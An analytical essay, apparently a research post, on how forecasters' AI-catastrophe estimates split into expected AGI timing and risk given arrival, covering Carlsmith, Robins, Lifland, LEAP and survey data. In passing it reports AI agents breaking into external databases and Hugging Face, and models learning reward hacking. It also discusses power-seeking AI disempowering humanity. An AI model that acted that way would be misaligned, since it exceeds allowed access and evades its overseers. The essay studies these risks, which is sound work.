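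The median expert gave 2%, which leaves a factor of about 2.1. On these assumptions, the fivefold gap is the product of three factors: 1.4 because AGI is more likely to arrive, 1.7 because it has more time before 2100, and 2.1 because experts expect it to be more dangerous over the same length of time. The 2070 date is only an example, and the last factor would be 2.8 if AGI arrived in 2050 instead. Either way, the experts seem to think that rapid progress makes AGI more dangerous, but by much less than a factor of five.

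A change in the mix of scenarios can raise the overall figure, just as a change in the mix of dates can. Suppose an expert puts the risk by 2100 at 2% with slow progress, 5% with moderate progress and 10% with rapid progress, and gives the three scenarios probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. If a year of fast progress changes those probabilities to 20%, 30% and 50%, the overall risk rises from about 5% to 6.9%.

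This calculation is hard to do for the real panel using LEAP's published numbers. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that panelists had predicted what percentage of the panel would, in December 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. They hadn't been asked for the probability of each scenario. Someone certain that 30% of the panel will choose "rapid" would answer 30%, even though they see almost no chance that most of the panel will choose it. Using such answers as weights could put the overall risk well above or below what the panelists believe.

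### The panelists' reasons

In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves policymakers and society less time to adapt. This claim concerns conditional risk, and it is consistent with the remaining factor of about two described above. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach the threshold of killing 10% of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead governments to impose protective rules first.

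Panelists also disagreed about what counts as an AI catastrophe. The median expert attributed about 67% of all catastrophic risk by 2100 to AI in the rapid world and about 30% in the slow one. Panelists who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without AI is hard to imagine. Those who gave it a low share thought the main dangers from other sources would remain substantial on their own.

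If the first group is right, some of the fivefold gap could come from relabeling. A nuclear war that began with a faulty AI warning system would count as an AI catastrophe in the rapid world, while a similar war in the slow world might count as an ordinary one. This effect appears small, judging by the medians. In the rapid world, experts put the risk of catastrophe from any cause at 15%, which leaves about 5 points for causes other than AI. In the slow world, they put AI risk at 2%, or 30% of the total, which also leaves about 5 points. If experts had relabeled many nuclear wars and pandemics as AI catastrophes in the rapid world, the remainder there should have been noticeably smaller.

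## What changed when individual forecasters revised their figures?

A panel's median can't show what any one member changed their mind about, but some forecasters publish the separate probabilities behind their figures, so we can see which ones they revised. In two cases where a forecaster's figure rose sharply, expecting AGI sooner explains little of the rise. Joe Carlsmith decided he had been too confident about surviving AGI, and Liam Robins decided he had discounted his own estimate too heavily. When Eli Lifland's timelines shortened in 2022, he expected this to raise his by-2100 figure, but only "a bit".

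### Joe Carlsmith: from 5% to more than 10%

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems seeking power for themselves would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe here is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy and persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand what they could gain by having power over people.

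He broke the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. The last column of the table shows the probabilities Eli Lifland gave the same premises in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Carlsmith's total if this premise alone became certain | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build such AI | 65% | 7.9% | 65% |
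| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 6.4% | 90% |
| 3. A version that won't seek power is much harder to build than one that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 12.8% | 75% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% | 90% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% | 80% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% | 95% |
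| All six | 5.1% | | 30% |

Only the first premise is about timing. If Carlsmith had become certain that such AI would be feasible by 2070 and changed nothing else, his total would have risen to 7.9%. In May 2022 he added a note saying his estimate was now above 10%, which is more than earlier arrival alone could produce. Of the other premises, only the third or the fifth could have raised the total to 10% by itself, and either would have had to rise from 40% to about 78%.

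The arithmetic doesn't quite rule out earlier arrival as the whole explanation, though, because Carlsmith gave his new estimate only as "more than 10%" and the arrival ceiling could be close to or above 10%. He wrote in 2021 that he would probably add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, and his 2022 note covers catastrophe from power-seeking AI in general. Adding those points gives a starting estimate of 6% or 7% and a ceiling between 9% and 11%. The ceiling also depends on what counts as arrival. AI that people could build but have no reason to build never arrives in practice, so we could count the second premise as part of arrival. The arrival probability is then 52%, and the ceiling is 9.9% even without the extra points.

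In his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith attributes his revision to conditional risk. Soon after publishing the report, he decided he had set that risk too low. Later in the essay, he asks whether he had really seen enough worrying evidence in the meantime to justify more than doubling his estimate. He says maybe he had, but the alternative is "I was just wrong".

He asks because a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone at 5% should therefore give themselves at most a 50% chance of later reaching 10%. If they thought the chance was 60%, the average of their future estimates would be at least 6%, so their estimate today should already be at least 6%.

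As in the waterfall example, a rise due to AGI's arrival can be quite likely under this rule, but on Carlsmith's 2021 numbers it would have brought his estimate only to 7.9%. A much higher estimate required either surprising evidence about the danger or a reason to think his old conditional risk was mistaken, and he attributes the change mostly to a mistake.

Suppose his 2022 estimate was exactly 10%. If he still gave the first premise 65%, conditional risk had risen from 7.9% to 15.4%, which accounts for the whole 4.9-point increase in his estimate. If he had also raised the first premise to 75%, the midpoint division would attribute 1.1 points to the higher chance of arrival and 3.8 to higher conditional risk. His reasons fit either of these cases better than one in which he only came to expect AI sooner.

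The comparison with Lifland requires no such guesses. Both men gave the first premise a probability of 65%, but Lifland's total risk estimate was almost six times as high, which put his conditional risk at 46%. They therefore disagreed only about what would happen once such AI was feasible.

Lifland thought the structure of the argument had pushed Carlsmith's estimate down. People hesitate to give any premise a very high probability because it feels overconfident, and multiplying many moderate probabilities gives a small number. He also thought the premises led readers to ask whether a particular AI system would take over, rather than how likely the world is to reach a state where nobody ever deploys one that does. The second question is more worrying because many companies and governments are building AI. He suggested considering which states of the world would be safe and how likely we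 are to reach one. Carlsmith replied that this approach was too broad because it would include problems such as people misusing well-behaved AI.

If Lifland is right about the bias, it mainly affects the five premises after the first and so lowers the estimate of conditional risk. A forecaster who later notices the bias and corrects for it will report a higher figure even if nothing has happened in AI. Carlsmith had tried to guard against the bias in 2021 by redoing the estimate with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. These also multiply to about 5%, but he admitted he had got used to thinking in terms of the original six, so this isn't a very independent check.

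### Liam Robins: from 3.38% to 17.42%

In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) revised the 3.38% figure he had published just over a year earlier. He starts with his *inside view*, the probability he gets from his own assessment of the arguments, and then adjusts it for outside considerations, such as what superforecasters think.

For the inside view, Robins uses a list of eleven possible reasons to expect things to turn out fine, compiled by Liron Shapira, who hosts debates about AI doom. Robins merges the fifth and sixth and doesn't put a number on the last, which is that worrying about AI doom is bad reasoning.

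| Claim | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AGI isn't coming soon (by about 2040) | 15% | 5% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% | 1% |
| Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% | 15% |
| Humans could identify a misaligned AGI and stop it from taking over | 20% | 30% |
| AI won't try to conquer the universe | 25% | 25% |
| Aligning superintelligence is a tractable problem | 20% | 20% |
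| Once we solve that problem, we'll enjoy peace | 80% | 80% |
| Unaligned superintelligence will spare us | 1% | 1% |
| **Inside view** | **37.5%** | **42.2%** |

These numbers don't form a single chain like Carlsmith's, but we can reproduce both of Robins's inside-view totals by assuming two routes to doom. On the first, AGI arrives by 2040, is hostile, and nobody aligns or stops it. On the second, AGI arrives without becoming a hostile force that humans can't align, but the future goes badly anyway, which has a 20% chance in that case. In the 2026 estimate, the first route contributes 33 percentage points and the second contributes 9.

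Between 2025 and 2026, Robins raised his probability of AGI by 2040 from 85% to 95%. That change alone would have raised his inside-view risk estimate from 37.5% to 41.9%, nearly all of its actual rise to 42.2%. Dividing each year's estimate by that year's probability of AGI gives a conditional risk of 44.2% in 2025 and 44.4% in 2026. By the midpoint method, 4.4 points of the 4.7-point rise come from the higher probability of AGI.

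Robins revised two of his views about the danger that year, but their effects on conditional risk almost cancelled out. He halved his probability that intelligence makes AI good, which by itself would have raised conditional risk from 44% to 49%. He also became more hopeful that humans could catch and stop a misaligned AGI, which by itself would have lowered it from 44% to 40%.

Both reactions came partly from the same kind of incident. Robins mentions AI systems that hacked into outside databases and did other things they admitted were wrong, which he takes as weak evidence that smarter AI won't automatically be better behaved. But such incidents also served as warnings, because they did damage without causing a catastrophe, and AI companies and officials responded. He used to worry that AI would go straight from harmless to deadly, with no time to react, and now thinks it more likely that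 the danger will emerge gradually. Someone who shared the first reaction but not the second could have raised their estimate of conditional risk by five points over the same year.

None of this explains how his published figure rose fivefold. In 2025 Robins had thought his inside view was far too high and multiplied it by about 0.09. His reasons were that past predictions of humanity's doom had all been wrong, superforecasters thought the risk was small, and AI developers and government officials didn't seem worried. Applying the same discount to the new inside view would have given 3.8%.

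By 2026 he had decided this was a mistake. He dropped the first and third reasons. He also stopped multiplying by a discount for the superforecasters and took a weighted average instead, with 60% of the weight on their median of 0.88% for an AI catastrophe by 2050 and 40% on his inside view. The table applies his changes one at a time.

| Change | Resulting figure |
|---|---|
| Published figure in 2025 | 3.4% |
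| Update the inside view to 42.2% | 3.8% |
| Drop the discounts for failed prophecies and unworried insiders | 8.4% |
| Average in the superforecasters' 0.88% instead of treating it as zero | 9.1% |
| Cut the weight on superforecasters from 80% to 60% | 17.4% |

The split depends on which change is counted first. If Robins had changed his method first, the old inside view would have given 15.5%, and updating it would then have added 1.9 points instead of 0.4. Averaging the two orders attributes 12.9 of the 14 points to the changed method and 1.2 to the inside view, of which about 1.1 comes from expecting AGI sooner. Robins also says that most of the increase came from no longer discounting his inside view so heavily.

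Anyone who had only his two headline estimates and his arrival probabilities would reach a very different conclusion. Dividing 3.38% by 85% and 17.42% by 95% gives conditional risks of 4% and 18%, which would suggest that the year's events had persuaded him that AGI was more than four times as dangerous as he had previously thought.

In one sense he did change his mind when he changed his method. All things considered, he now thinks AGI is much more dangerous than he did in 2025, because he puts less trust in the people and arguments that used to reassure him. He is partly responding to events, since he notes that AI companies' leaders and staff have become much more outspoken about the risks. But for the most part he thinks he should have given a figure of about 15% in the first place, so, like Carlsmith, he was mainly correcting his earlier reasoning.

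The last row of the table, which adds more than eight points, reflects Robins's lower trust in superforecasters. He gives two reasons for it. They are good at short-term questions that repeat, which is little evidence of how well they can predict human extinction. They have also badly underestimated AI progress, including on the International Mathematical Olympiad, and he infers that they might have underestimated the danger by a similar margin.

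This is a less direct way of treating faster progress as evidence of greater danger. It could be right if the same habit, perhaps a general expectation that little will change, caused both errors. But the 2022 tournament found no clear link between accuracy and estimates of long-run risk, so it gives this reasoning little support. If Robins had relied only on his first reason and cut the weight to 70%, his estimate would have been 13.3%.

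Expecting AGI sooner can't raise his figure much further. He already gives it a 95% chance of arriving by 2040, and raising that to 100% would increase his inside view only to 44.4% and his headline figure to 18.3%. If he publishes a much higher number next year, he will have changed his mind about how dangerous AGI is or whose views to trust.

### Eli Lifland's "a bit"

Lifland and other forecasters had badly underestimated how quickly AI would improve on MATH, a test of competition mathematics problems. In *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020–2022*, published in July 2022, he describes how this mistake and some further thinking changed his timelines for AGI or similarly transformative AI. He had given roughly a 10% chance by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two thirds by 2100. His new estimates were about 20% by 2036 and 50% by around 2050, with a substantial chance of a much later date.

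He then wrote that his shorter timelines "should also increase my p(AI doom by 2100) a bit". This inference is sound because he applies it to the risk by a fixed date, not the risk given AGI.

"A bit" is also about the right size. His old probability of AGI by 2100 was two thirds, so earlier arrival could have multiplied his risk figure by at most 1.5, and only if he had become certain of AGI this century, which he hadn't. He didn't publish a new probability for 2100, but moving his median to 2050 and keeping the shape of the later part of his old distribution gives about 74%. That would raise a by-2100 risk figure of 30% to about 33%. The same news would have roughly doubled a by-2036 risk figure, because his probability of AGI by then had risen from about 10% to 20%.

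In the next sentence he guessed that his by-2100 figure would end up between 20% and 60%, since he was still working out his views. He later clarified that this accounted for most of the range, not the surprise about MATH. If AGI has a 74% chance of arriving by 2100, the range corresponds to a conditional risk of 27% to 81%. His uncertainty about how dangerous AGI would be was therefore many times larger than the effect of the new timelines.

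Because he described the two parts separately, we know that AI's success at mathematics hadn't convinced him it was deadly, and that his range of possible answers would have been wide even if the MATH results had come in exactly as he expected. If he had said nothing for a few months and then announced a figure of 50%, many readers would have assumed that the success at mathematics had convinced him.

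The MATH results also made Lifland less skeptical that scaling up language models like GPT-3 would eventually lead to AGI. That affects what kind of AGI he expects as well as when, and some kinds may be easier to control than others. He could reasonably have raised or lowered his conditional risk for that reason, but that would have been a separate judgment from the one about timing.

### Are personal figures too loose to divide?

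Some critics would say that this arithmetic takes the numbers too seriously. The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggests that people who find the question too complicated "just make up a number". He contrasts this with the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's remedy for vague predictions, which was to tie them to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. Waiting doesn't work well for predictions of human extinction, because nobody would be left to check whether they were right. Harford also points out that people make predictions for many reasons besides accuracy, including small talk, attention and reputation.

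A commenter on Isaac King's post *Stop talking about p(doom)* doubted that even splitting p(doom) into a chance of AGI and a chance of doom given AGI would make it better grounded. The commenter argued that wrong forecasts about sports or insurance can cost their authors money, whereas people who warn of doom don't expect to be around if they are right. The commenter would be more convinced by an explanation of how a particular development raises or lowers a risk.

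The forecasters' own reports support this objection. Carlsmith reported in 2021 that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. When he used low and then high values for all his premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. A rise from 5% to 10% is within his normal variation, so without his explanation we couldn't be sure that it was a revision.

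Robins's figure is just as fragile, although he reports it to two decimal places. He calls his 60% weight on the superforecasters largely arbitrary and says he could have averaged the estimates on a logarithmic scale. If he had averaged the logarithms of the odds with the same weights, his headline figure would have been about 5% instead of 17.42%. The choice of averaging method affects his figure far more than anything that happened in AI between his two posts.

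But the looseness affects some conclusions much more than others. Whichever way Robins averages in the superforecasters, his inside view rose because he became surer that AGI would arrive by 2040, and his conditional risk hardly moved. He may be wrong about both. The division only shows which of his beliefs changed, so his numbers need to reflect what he thinks but don't need to be accurate. When both factors are little more than guesses, it makes sense to report which one moved and roughly how much, and to ignore the decimals.

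Separating the factors also helps with Harford's complaint about scoring, because forecasts about AI progress are easier to test than forecasts about doom. After the MATH results, Lifland moved his median date for AI winning a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033. AI reached that level in 2025, so even his revised date was too late. This is a reason to take his later timelines with some caution, but it isn't evidence that his estimate of conditional risk was too low. If he had given only a single combined number, we couldn't tell which factor the mistake should count against.

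Conditional risk is harder to check, but it may still be possible. Harford mentions forecasts of smaller AI disasters, such as ones that kill a thousand people. We could observe whether these happen, which might help us estimate the larger risks. If AGI-like systems keep arriving on schedule and the smaller disasters don't happen, people who estimate a high conditional risk should probably lower their estimates.

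Asking which factor changed is a good way to get the kind of explanation the commenter prefers to numbers. "My P(doom) went from 3% to 17%" doesn't show a reader which premises to dispute. Once Robins lists his premises, a critic can say that AGI by 2040 is less certain than he thinks, or that the superforecasters' poor record on AI progress is a bad reason to distrust them about extinction. Carlsmith said he used numbers mainly because he thought they would communicate his best guesses better than a phrase like "significant risk" and make disagreement more productive. This worked with Lifland, who could accept the 65% for timing and criticize the other premises.

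One of Harford's own examples supports breaking the figure down. In it, planners at a large mainframe company carefully forecast how much computing power the world would want in the 1980s and 1990s. Their total might have been perfectly accurate, but they hadn't seriously considered whether that power would be in the mainframes they sold or in laptops and game consoles.

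## Does earlier arrival itself raise the risk given arrival?

If someone thinks AGI is more dangerous the sooner it comes, shorter timelines alone raise their estimate of the risk given arrival. Measuring the size of this effect requires knowing how people's risk estimates vary with the date of arrival, which surveys rarely collect.

### One forecaster's risk, period by period

Eli Lifland asked two online forums this question in September 2022. In *Forecasting thread* (elifland, 2022), he gave his own probability that AGI would arrive in each of five periods, and his estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe if it did. The last column of the table shows a hypothetical distribution with earlier arrival dates.

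| AGI arrives | Risk if it arrives then | Lifland's date mix | Earlier date mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 65% | 1% | 0% |
| 2025–2030 | 60% | 8% | 40% |
| 2030–2040 | 55% | 28% | 40% |
| 2040–2060 | 50% | 25% | 12% |
| After 2060 | 45% | 38% | 8% |
| **Total risk** | | **50.45%** | **55.6%** |

Each total is the average of the five risks, weighted by the date mix. Moving to the earlier mix adds about five points, although none of the five risks changes. That rise is small given that the chance of AGI before 2040 goes from 37% to 80%.

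The rise is small because Lifland thought the date mattered "a fair bit but not an overwhelming amount". He split his 50% chance of success into three scenarios. In the first (10 percentage points), making AI safe turns out to be fairly easy, and the date hardly matters. In the second (20 points), researchers solve the problem mainly through hard technical work, and extra years probably help. In the third (20 points), governments and companies also slow AI down to give researchers more time, and he wasn't sure whether a later date would make that more or less likely.

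The date mattered more in other forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo entered 95%, 90%, 75%, 50% and 50% for the same five periods in the thread's poll. The thread also became a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, and *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on* (2022) lists 50%, 50%, 28%, 16% and 15%. With Lifland's two date mixes, Kokotajlo's total would rise from 61% to 76%, and the Metaculus total from 22% to 34%. (The last Metaculus period ends in 2099, so its total is approximate.) The same news about timing could therefore raise one forecast of conditional risk by a tenth and another by more than half.

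Of the 37 people in the poll who gave a risk both for AGI arriving in 2025–2030 and for AGI arriving after 2060, 35 gave a lower one for the later period. Their median fell from 70% to 34%. Most of them were already worried about AI. The thread never defined AGI, and a reader who asked which definition to use got no answer.

### From two parts to three

The risk effect in the two-part division includes any change in the date mix, so we can split it further into two parts. The arrival effect stays the same.

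date-mix effect = average arrival × sum over periods of (change in the period's share × its average risk)

date-specific effect = average arrival × sum over periods of (change in the period's risk × its average share)

A period's share is the fraction of the arrival probability that falls in that period. Each average is again the midpoint of the old and new values.

The forecaster whose by-2100 figure rose from 6% to 10.8% had an arrival effect of 3.3 points and a risk effect of 1.5. Suppose this forecaster originally thought AGI was equally likely to arrive before or after 2050, if it came this century, and put the risk at 12% for arrival in the earlier period and 8% for the later one. The forecaster now places three quarters of the arrival probability before 2050 and puts the two risks at 13% and 9%.

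| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AGI by 2100 | 60% | 90% |
| Share arriving before 2050 | 50% | 75% |
| Risk if before 2050 | 12% | 13% |
| Risk if 2050–2100 | 8% | 9% |
| Conditional risk | 10% | 12% |
| By-2100 figure | 6% | 10.8% |

The shift toward the earlier period raises conditional risk by one point, because a quarter of the arrival probability moves to a period that is on average four points riskier. Higher risk estimates for both periods add the other point. The average arrival probability is 75%, so each point of conditional risk adds 0.75 points to the risk by 2100. Of the 4.8-point rise in that risk, 4.05 points come from expecting AGI sooner and 0.75 from thinking it more dangerous at a given date.

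The arrival ceiling needs the same correction. This forecaster's 10.8% is above the ceiling of 10%, but neither date-specific risk has to have risen. If the risks had stayed at 12% and 8% and the whole 90% chance of arrival had moved to before 2050, the figure would also have been 10.8%. When risk varies with the date, earlier arrival can raise the figure no higher than the highest date-specific risk, which is 12% here. Few people publish their date-specific risks, so readers can rarely calculate this limit. If a forecaster is known to think that early AGI is more dangerous, a figure slightly above the ordinary ceiling is only weak evidence that their date-specific risks rose.

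For most by-2100 figures, the date-mix effect will be much smaller than the arrival effect. Lifland's thread had no deadline and his probabilities added up to 100%, so there was no arrival effect. To add a 2100 deadline, we can suppose that 26 of the 38 percentage points he put on AGI after 2060 fall after 2100, which fits the 74% chance of AGI by 2100 estimated for him above. We can also suppose that 2 of the 8 points after 2060 in the mix with earlier dates fall after 2100. His by-2100 figure would then rise by about 16 points, from 39% to 55%, with 13 points due to arrival and 3 to the date mix. For someone already nearly certain of AGI this century, the date mix would account for most of the change, because the chance of arrival could barely rise.

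### When does news about timing leave the risks alone?

Keeping Lifland's five risks fixed while changing the probabilities of the arrival dates assumes that whatever made AGI look closer doesn't affect how dangerous it would be at a given date. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey studied this kind of assumption when he developed a rule for updating on evidence that doesn't make you certain of anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains the rule with his example of a gambler who is confident that a horse called Mudrunner does well on muddy courses. Suppose the gambler gives Mudrunner a 60% chance of winning on mud and 20% on dry ground. If the gambler sees heavy clouds and raises the chance of mud from 30% to 80%, the chance of a win rises from 32% to 52%. The 60% and the 20% stay the same because the clouds changed only the gambler's beliefs about the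 ground.

Jeffrey's rule applies only if those two numbers stay the same, which philosophers call the *rigidity condition*. The mathematician Carl Wagner explains in *Postscript to Richard Jeffrey's Conditioning, Kinematics, and Exchangeability* that you adopt this condition after judging that you have learned nothing that would change the probabilities given each possibility. That judgment is about a particular piece of evidence and can be wrong. If the gambler had seen Mudrunner limping under the clouds, the 60% would have to change too. *Radical Probabilism and Bayesian Conditioning* (2022) notes that Jeffrey himself denied that the condition always holds.

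Whether the condition holds also depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. If we distinguish only "AGI by 2100" from "no AGI by 2100", news that moves AGI's expected arrival from the 2070s to the 2030s breaks the condition for anyone who thinks AGI would be riskier in the 2030s. Dividing the century into periods may restore it. But if the news also shows what kind of AI is coming, we have to divide each period by kind of AI as well.

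Suppose a forecaster is certain that AGI will arrive eventually and gives it a 30% chance of arriving before 2040. AGI that arrives before then would be one of two equally likely kinds. One is built mainly by training on human writing and has a 5% risk of catastrophe, and the other is built mainly by trial and error in simulated environments and has a 20% risk. The risk for AGI before 2040 is therefore 12.5%. The risk for later AGI is 10%, which makes the total risk 10.75%. The forecaster then raises the chance of AGI before 2040 to 60%, for one of three reasons.

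| News | Chance that early AGI is the text-trained kind | Risk if before 2040 | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip factories open ahead of schedule | 50% | 12.5% | 11.5% |
| A text-trained model does a month of research unaided | 80% | 8% | 8.8% |
| A model trained by trial and error does the same | 20% | 17% | 14.2% |

The chip-factory report changes only the date mix, so the rigidity condition holds and the total rises slightly. The other two reports bring AGI forward by the same amount, but one lowers the total and the other raises it, because they also change which kind of AGI the forecaster expects. The forecaster's view of how dangerous each kind is stays the same. In the three-part division, the change caused by a different mix of kinds counts as a date-specific effect.

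Unlike the chip factory example, real news seldom affects only when AGI arrives. In practice, even cheap chips may favor methods that need a lot of computing power, and some of those may be harder to control than others. METR's November finding about Anthropic is mainly about speed, but the speed came largely from AI doing AI research. If that continues, the step from AGI to something far more capable could be short, which is a reason to raise both the probability that AGI arrives in 2028 and the risk if it does.

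Shorter timelines can also change what a late arrival would imply. One participant in Lifland's thread, who expected AGI soon, had been inclined to say that humanity would probably be fine if the people predicting AGI around 2040 were right. But they gave a higher risk for AGI arriving in the 2040s. To someone with short timelines, a late date suggests that something unusual has held AI back. For example, a frightening accident in 2025 might have led to a ban that lasted until North Korea built AGI with much cheaper hardware. The more confident you are that AGI is near, the larger the share of your probability for the 2040s that goes to worlds like that one.

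This breaks the rigidity condition for the late periods, but those periods affect the total least once timelines have shortened. In the earlier date mix above, AGI has only a 20% chance of arriving after 2040, so adding ten points to the risk in both late periods would raise Lifland's total from 55.6% to 57.6%.

Some philosophers object that Jeffrey's rule is too rigid even for ordinary cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from Jonathan Weisberg, in which you see a jelly bean that looks red and later learn that the lighting was deceptive. You should become less sure that it is red, but if you had used Jeffrey's rule on the color alone, you would treat the lighting as irrelevant. Forecasters can run into the same problem if a high test score makes AGI look closer and the answers turn out to have leaked into the model's training data. Someone who had applied the rule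 to arrival dates alone would have no way to take the update back. To divide a catastrophe figure, though, we need the condition to hold only for catastrophe.

### Less time to prepare

The main reason to expect earlier AGI to be more dangerous is that researchers would have had less time to make it safe. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses a simple model of this effect, based on a guess that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe and that each further year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. The rate is constant because the paper assumes that opposing effects on the pace of research roughly cancel out. Progress should slow because researchers solve the easy problems first, but it should also speed up as the field grows and as experiments become more relevant because existing systems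 are more like superintelligence.

With those numbers, superintelligence would have a 12% risk if it arrived in 2060 and a 25% risk if it arrived in 2047, the years by which AI researchers surveyed in 2022 and 2023, respectively, gave AGI an even chance. If they had all agreed with the model and treated AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, their estimates of the danger should have roughly doubled between the surveys, but the median didn't change. Lifland's numbers fall much more slowly, by five percentage points between the 2030s and the period from 2040 to 2060, or about a third of a point a year. All of these rates are guesses, and the paper calls its own very uncertain.

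A good reply is that a year of safety research before AGI exists may reduce risk much less than a year afterwards. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that until AGI exists, safety researchers can't study the system they are trying to make safe. Once it exists, they can test it in confinement, look for ways it fails and use it to help with their work. He expects very rapid safety progress for the first weeks or months, fast progress for perhaps another year, and then diminishing returns. Suppose each year before AGI removes one point of risk, and the first year of studying the finished system before release removes ten. AGI that arrives ten years early and is studied for a year before release would then be as safe as AGI that arrives on the original date and is released immediately.

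That reply depends on someone being willing to wait. Bostrom thinks the length of the pause may be easier to choose than the date of AGI, but warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good. A company with rivals a few months behind may feel unable to spend a year testing. Earlier arrival is therefore most dangerous when it results from a race, because a race shortens both the slow years before AGI and the valuable months after it.

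In Bostrom's model, the risk from superintelligence falls the longer people wait to launch it. He often favors launching early anyway, because people alive today keep dying while they wait for the medical advances it might bring. He calculates that if superintelligence would extend the average remaining life from 40 years to 1,400, launching at once would increase people's life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone was below about 97%. Readers could easily mistake this for a claim that earlier superintelligence is safer, but someone could accept his argument and still raise their estimate of conditional risk when their timelines shorten.

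Governments and the public also need time. In an online discussion in 2022, one commenter argued that a forecaster who came to expect AGI much sooner should also expect less competent governments, less progress in understanding how AI systems work and fewer useful warnings from minor disasters. The commenter contrasted this with a world where AGI is still at least five years away in 2035. By then, policymakers would have studied the arguments, countries would probably have signed treaties, and safety research would have many more brilliant people with years of experience. The commenter still considered that world dangerous, but gave it a better than even chance of turning out well.

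LEAP's panelists made a similar point about rapid progress. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. Its plan would slow research, force AI companies to be more transparent, and spread power across more companies and countries.

This argument's obvious weakness is that people may not use the time. Governments paid little attention to advanced AI for decades when it seemed far away, and ten more years of that would have done little to prepare them. The AI Futures Project seems to recognize this, since most of its plan covers what to do during the delay. Another online commenter argued that slowing AI down just before it becomes very dangerous is worth much more than slowing it down earlier. By then, people would have powerful systems to study and clear evidence of the risk to act on. If that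 is right, the length of time the world spends with nearly dangerous AI matters most, and AGI in 2032 after a slow final stretch could be safer than AGI in 2045 after a sudden jump.

### Could AGI be safer if it comes sooner?

The best argument that earlier arrival could lower the risk is that AGI built soon would probably grow out of language models, which may be easier to align than the systems people once expected. Many early arguments about AI risk imagined an agent that became very capable while pursuing some simple goal, and only later, if ever, learned what humans value. Language models learn a great deal about human values from their training text before they can do much in the world. For this reason, one forum commenter's estimated chance of doom fell even though language models had also shortened the commenter's timelines. To the commenter, machines now seemed more likely to understand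 what people mean by "good" before they could seriously deceive anyone. If AGI takes until 2060, that will probably be because language models weren't enough, and whatever replaces them might lack this advantage.

A model can understand what people want and still not act on it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, presumably knew that people would object. Developers also increasingly train recent models by rewarding them for completing tasks, which can teach them to get the reward in ways nobody wanted. Another writer, who found the training on text reassuring, still worried that teaching a model one bad habit, such as writing faulty code, can make it behave badly in unrelated ways, and that future systems may not be trained mainly on text. So the argument supports a lower risk estimate for early AGI than people would have given in 2015. It gives less support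 to the claim that AGI in 2028 would be safer than the same kind of AGI in 2035, after seven more years of work on it.

Delay might also leave AI to less careful developers. elifland was unsure whether longer timelines would help countries and companies coordinate, because people with no concern for safety might be leading the race by then. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* adds that computer hardware keeps getting cheaper during a delay. If only a few rich companies can afford to build superintelligence, inspectors can find them, and they can pay for safety teams. Once small groups can afford it, there are more competitors to coordinate, and some will neglect safety. In the worst case, anyone could build superintelligence on a personal computer. A war between great powers, or worse relations between them, during the delay could also make agreements harder and competition more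 reckless.

The strength of this argument depends on how long the delay is and what causes it. Hostile newcomers have time to catch up over thirty years, but much less over five. If governments cause the delay by restricting advanced chips, they can partly control whether hardware becomes cheap. The race in 2026 is already quite hostile, so waiting could improve relations as easily as worsen them. Lifland guessed that later arrival would help coordination slightly, since it would probably bring more warnings first.

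Another reason to want AGI early, which has no bearing on conditional risk, is that safe superintelligence could protect people from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* uses Toby Ord's estimates to put the combined danger from other new technologies at about 8% this century, close to his 10% for AI. If most of that 8% would come before superintelligence could prevent it, hurrying might reduce the total danger to humanity while making an AI catastrophe more likely. People who favor speed for this reason and people who oppose it may therefore agree completely about how dangerous AGI would be at each date.

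The arguments that earlier arrival raises the risk are probably stronger than those against, mainly because more preparation seldom hurts and the opposing arguments depend on a delay going wrong in some particular way. But they don't establish precisely how much the risk rises for each year sooner that AI arrives. A forecaster whose timelines shorten by five years can reasonably add a few points to their conditional risk, but should give a reason besides the date if they double it.

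### What 59 AI safety leaders said

A February 2026 survey, the one Buck Shlegeris commented on, asked attendees of the Summit on Existential Security about AI timelines and risk. The summit is an invitation-only event for leaders in the field, and 59 attendees agreed to share their answers. The survey defined AGI as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical ones. The median year by which respondents gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving was 2033. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher risk, with a correlation of −0.25 between the AGI year and the risk.

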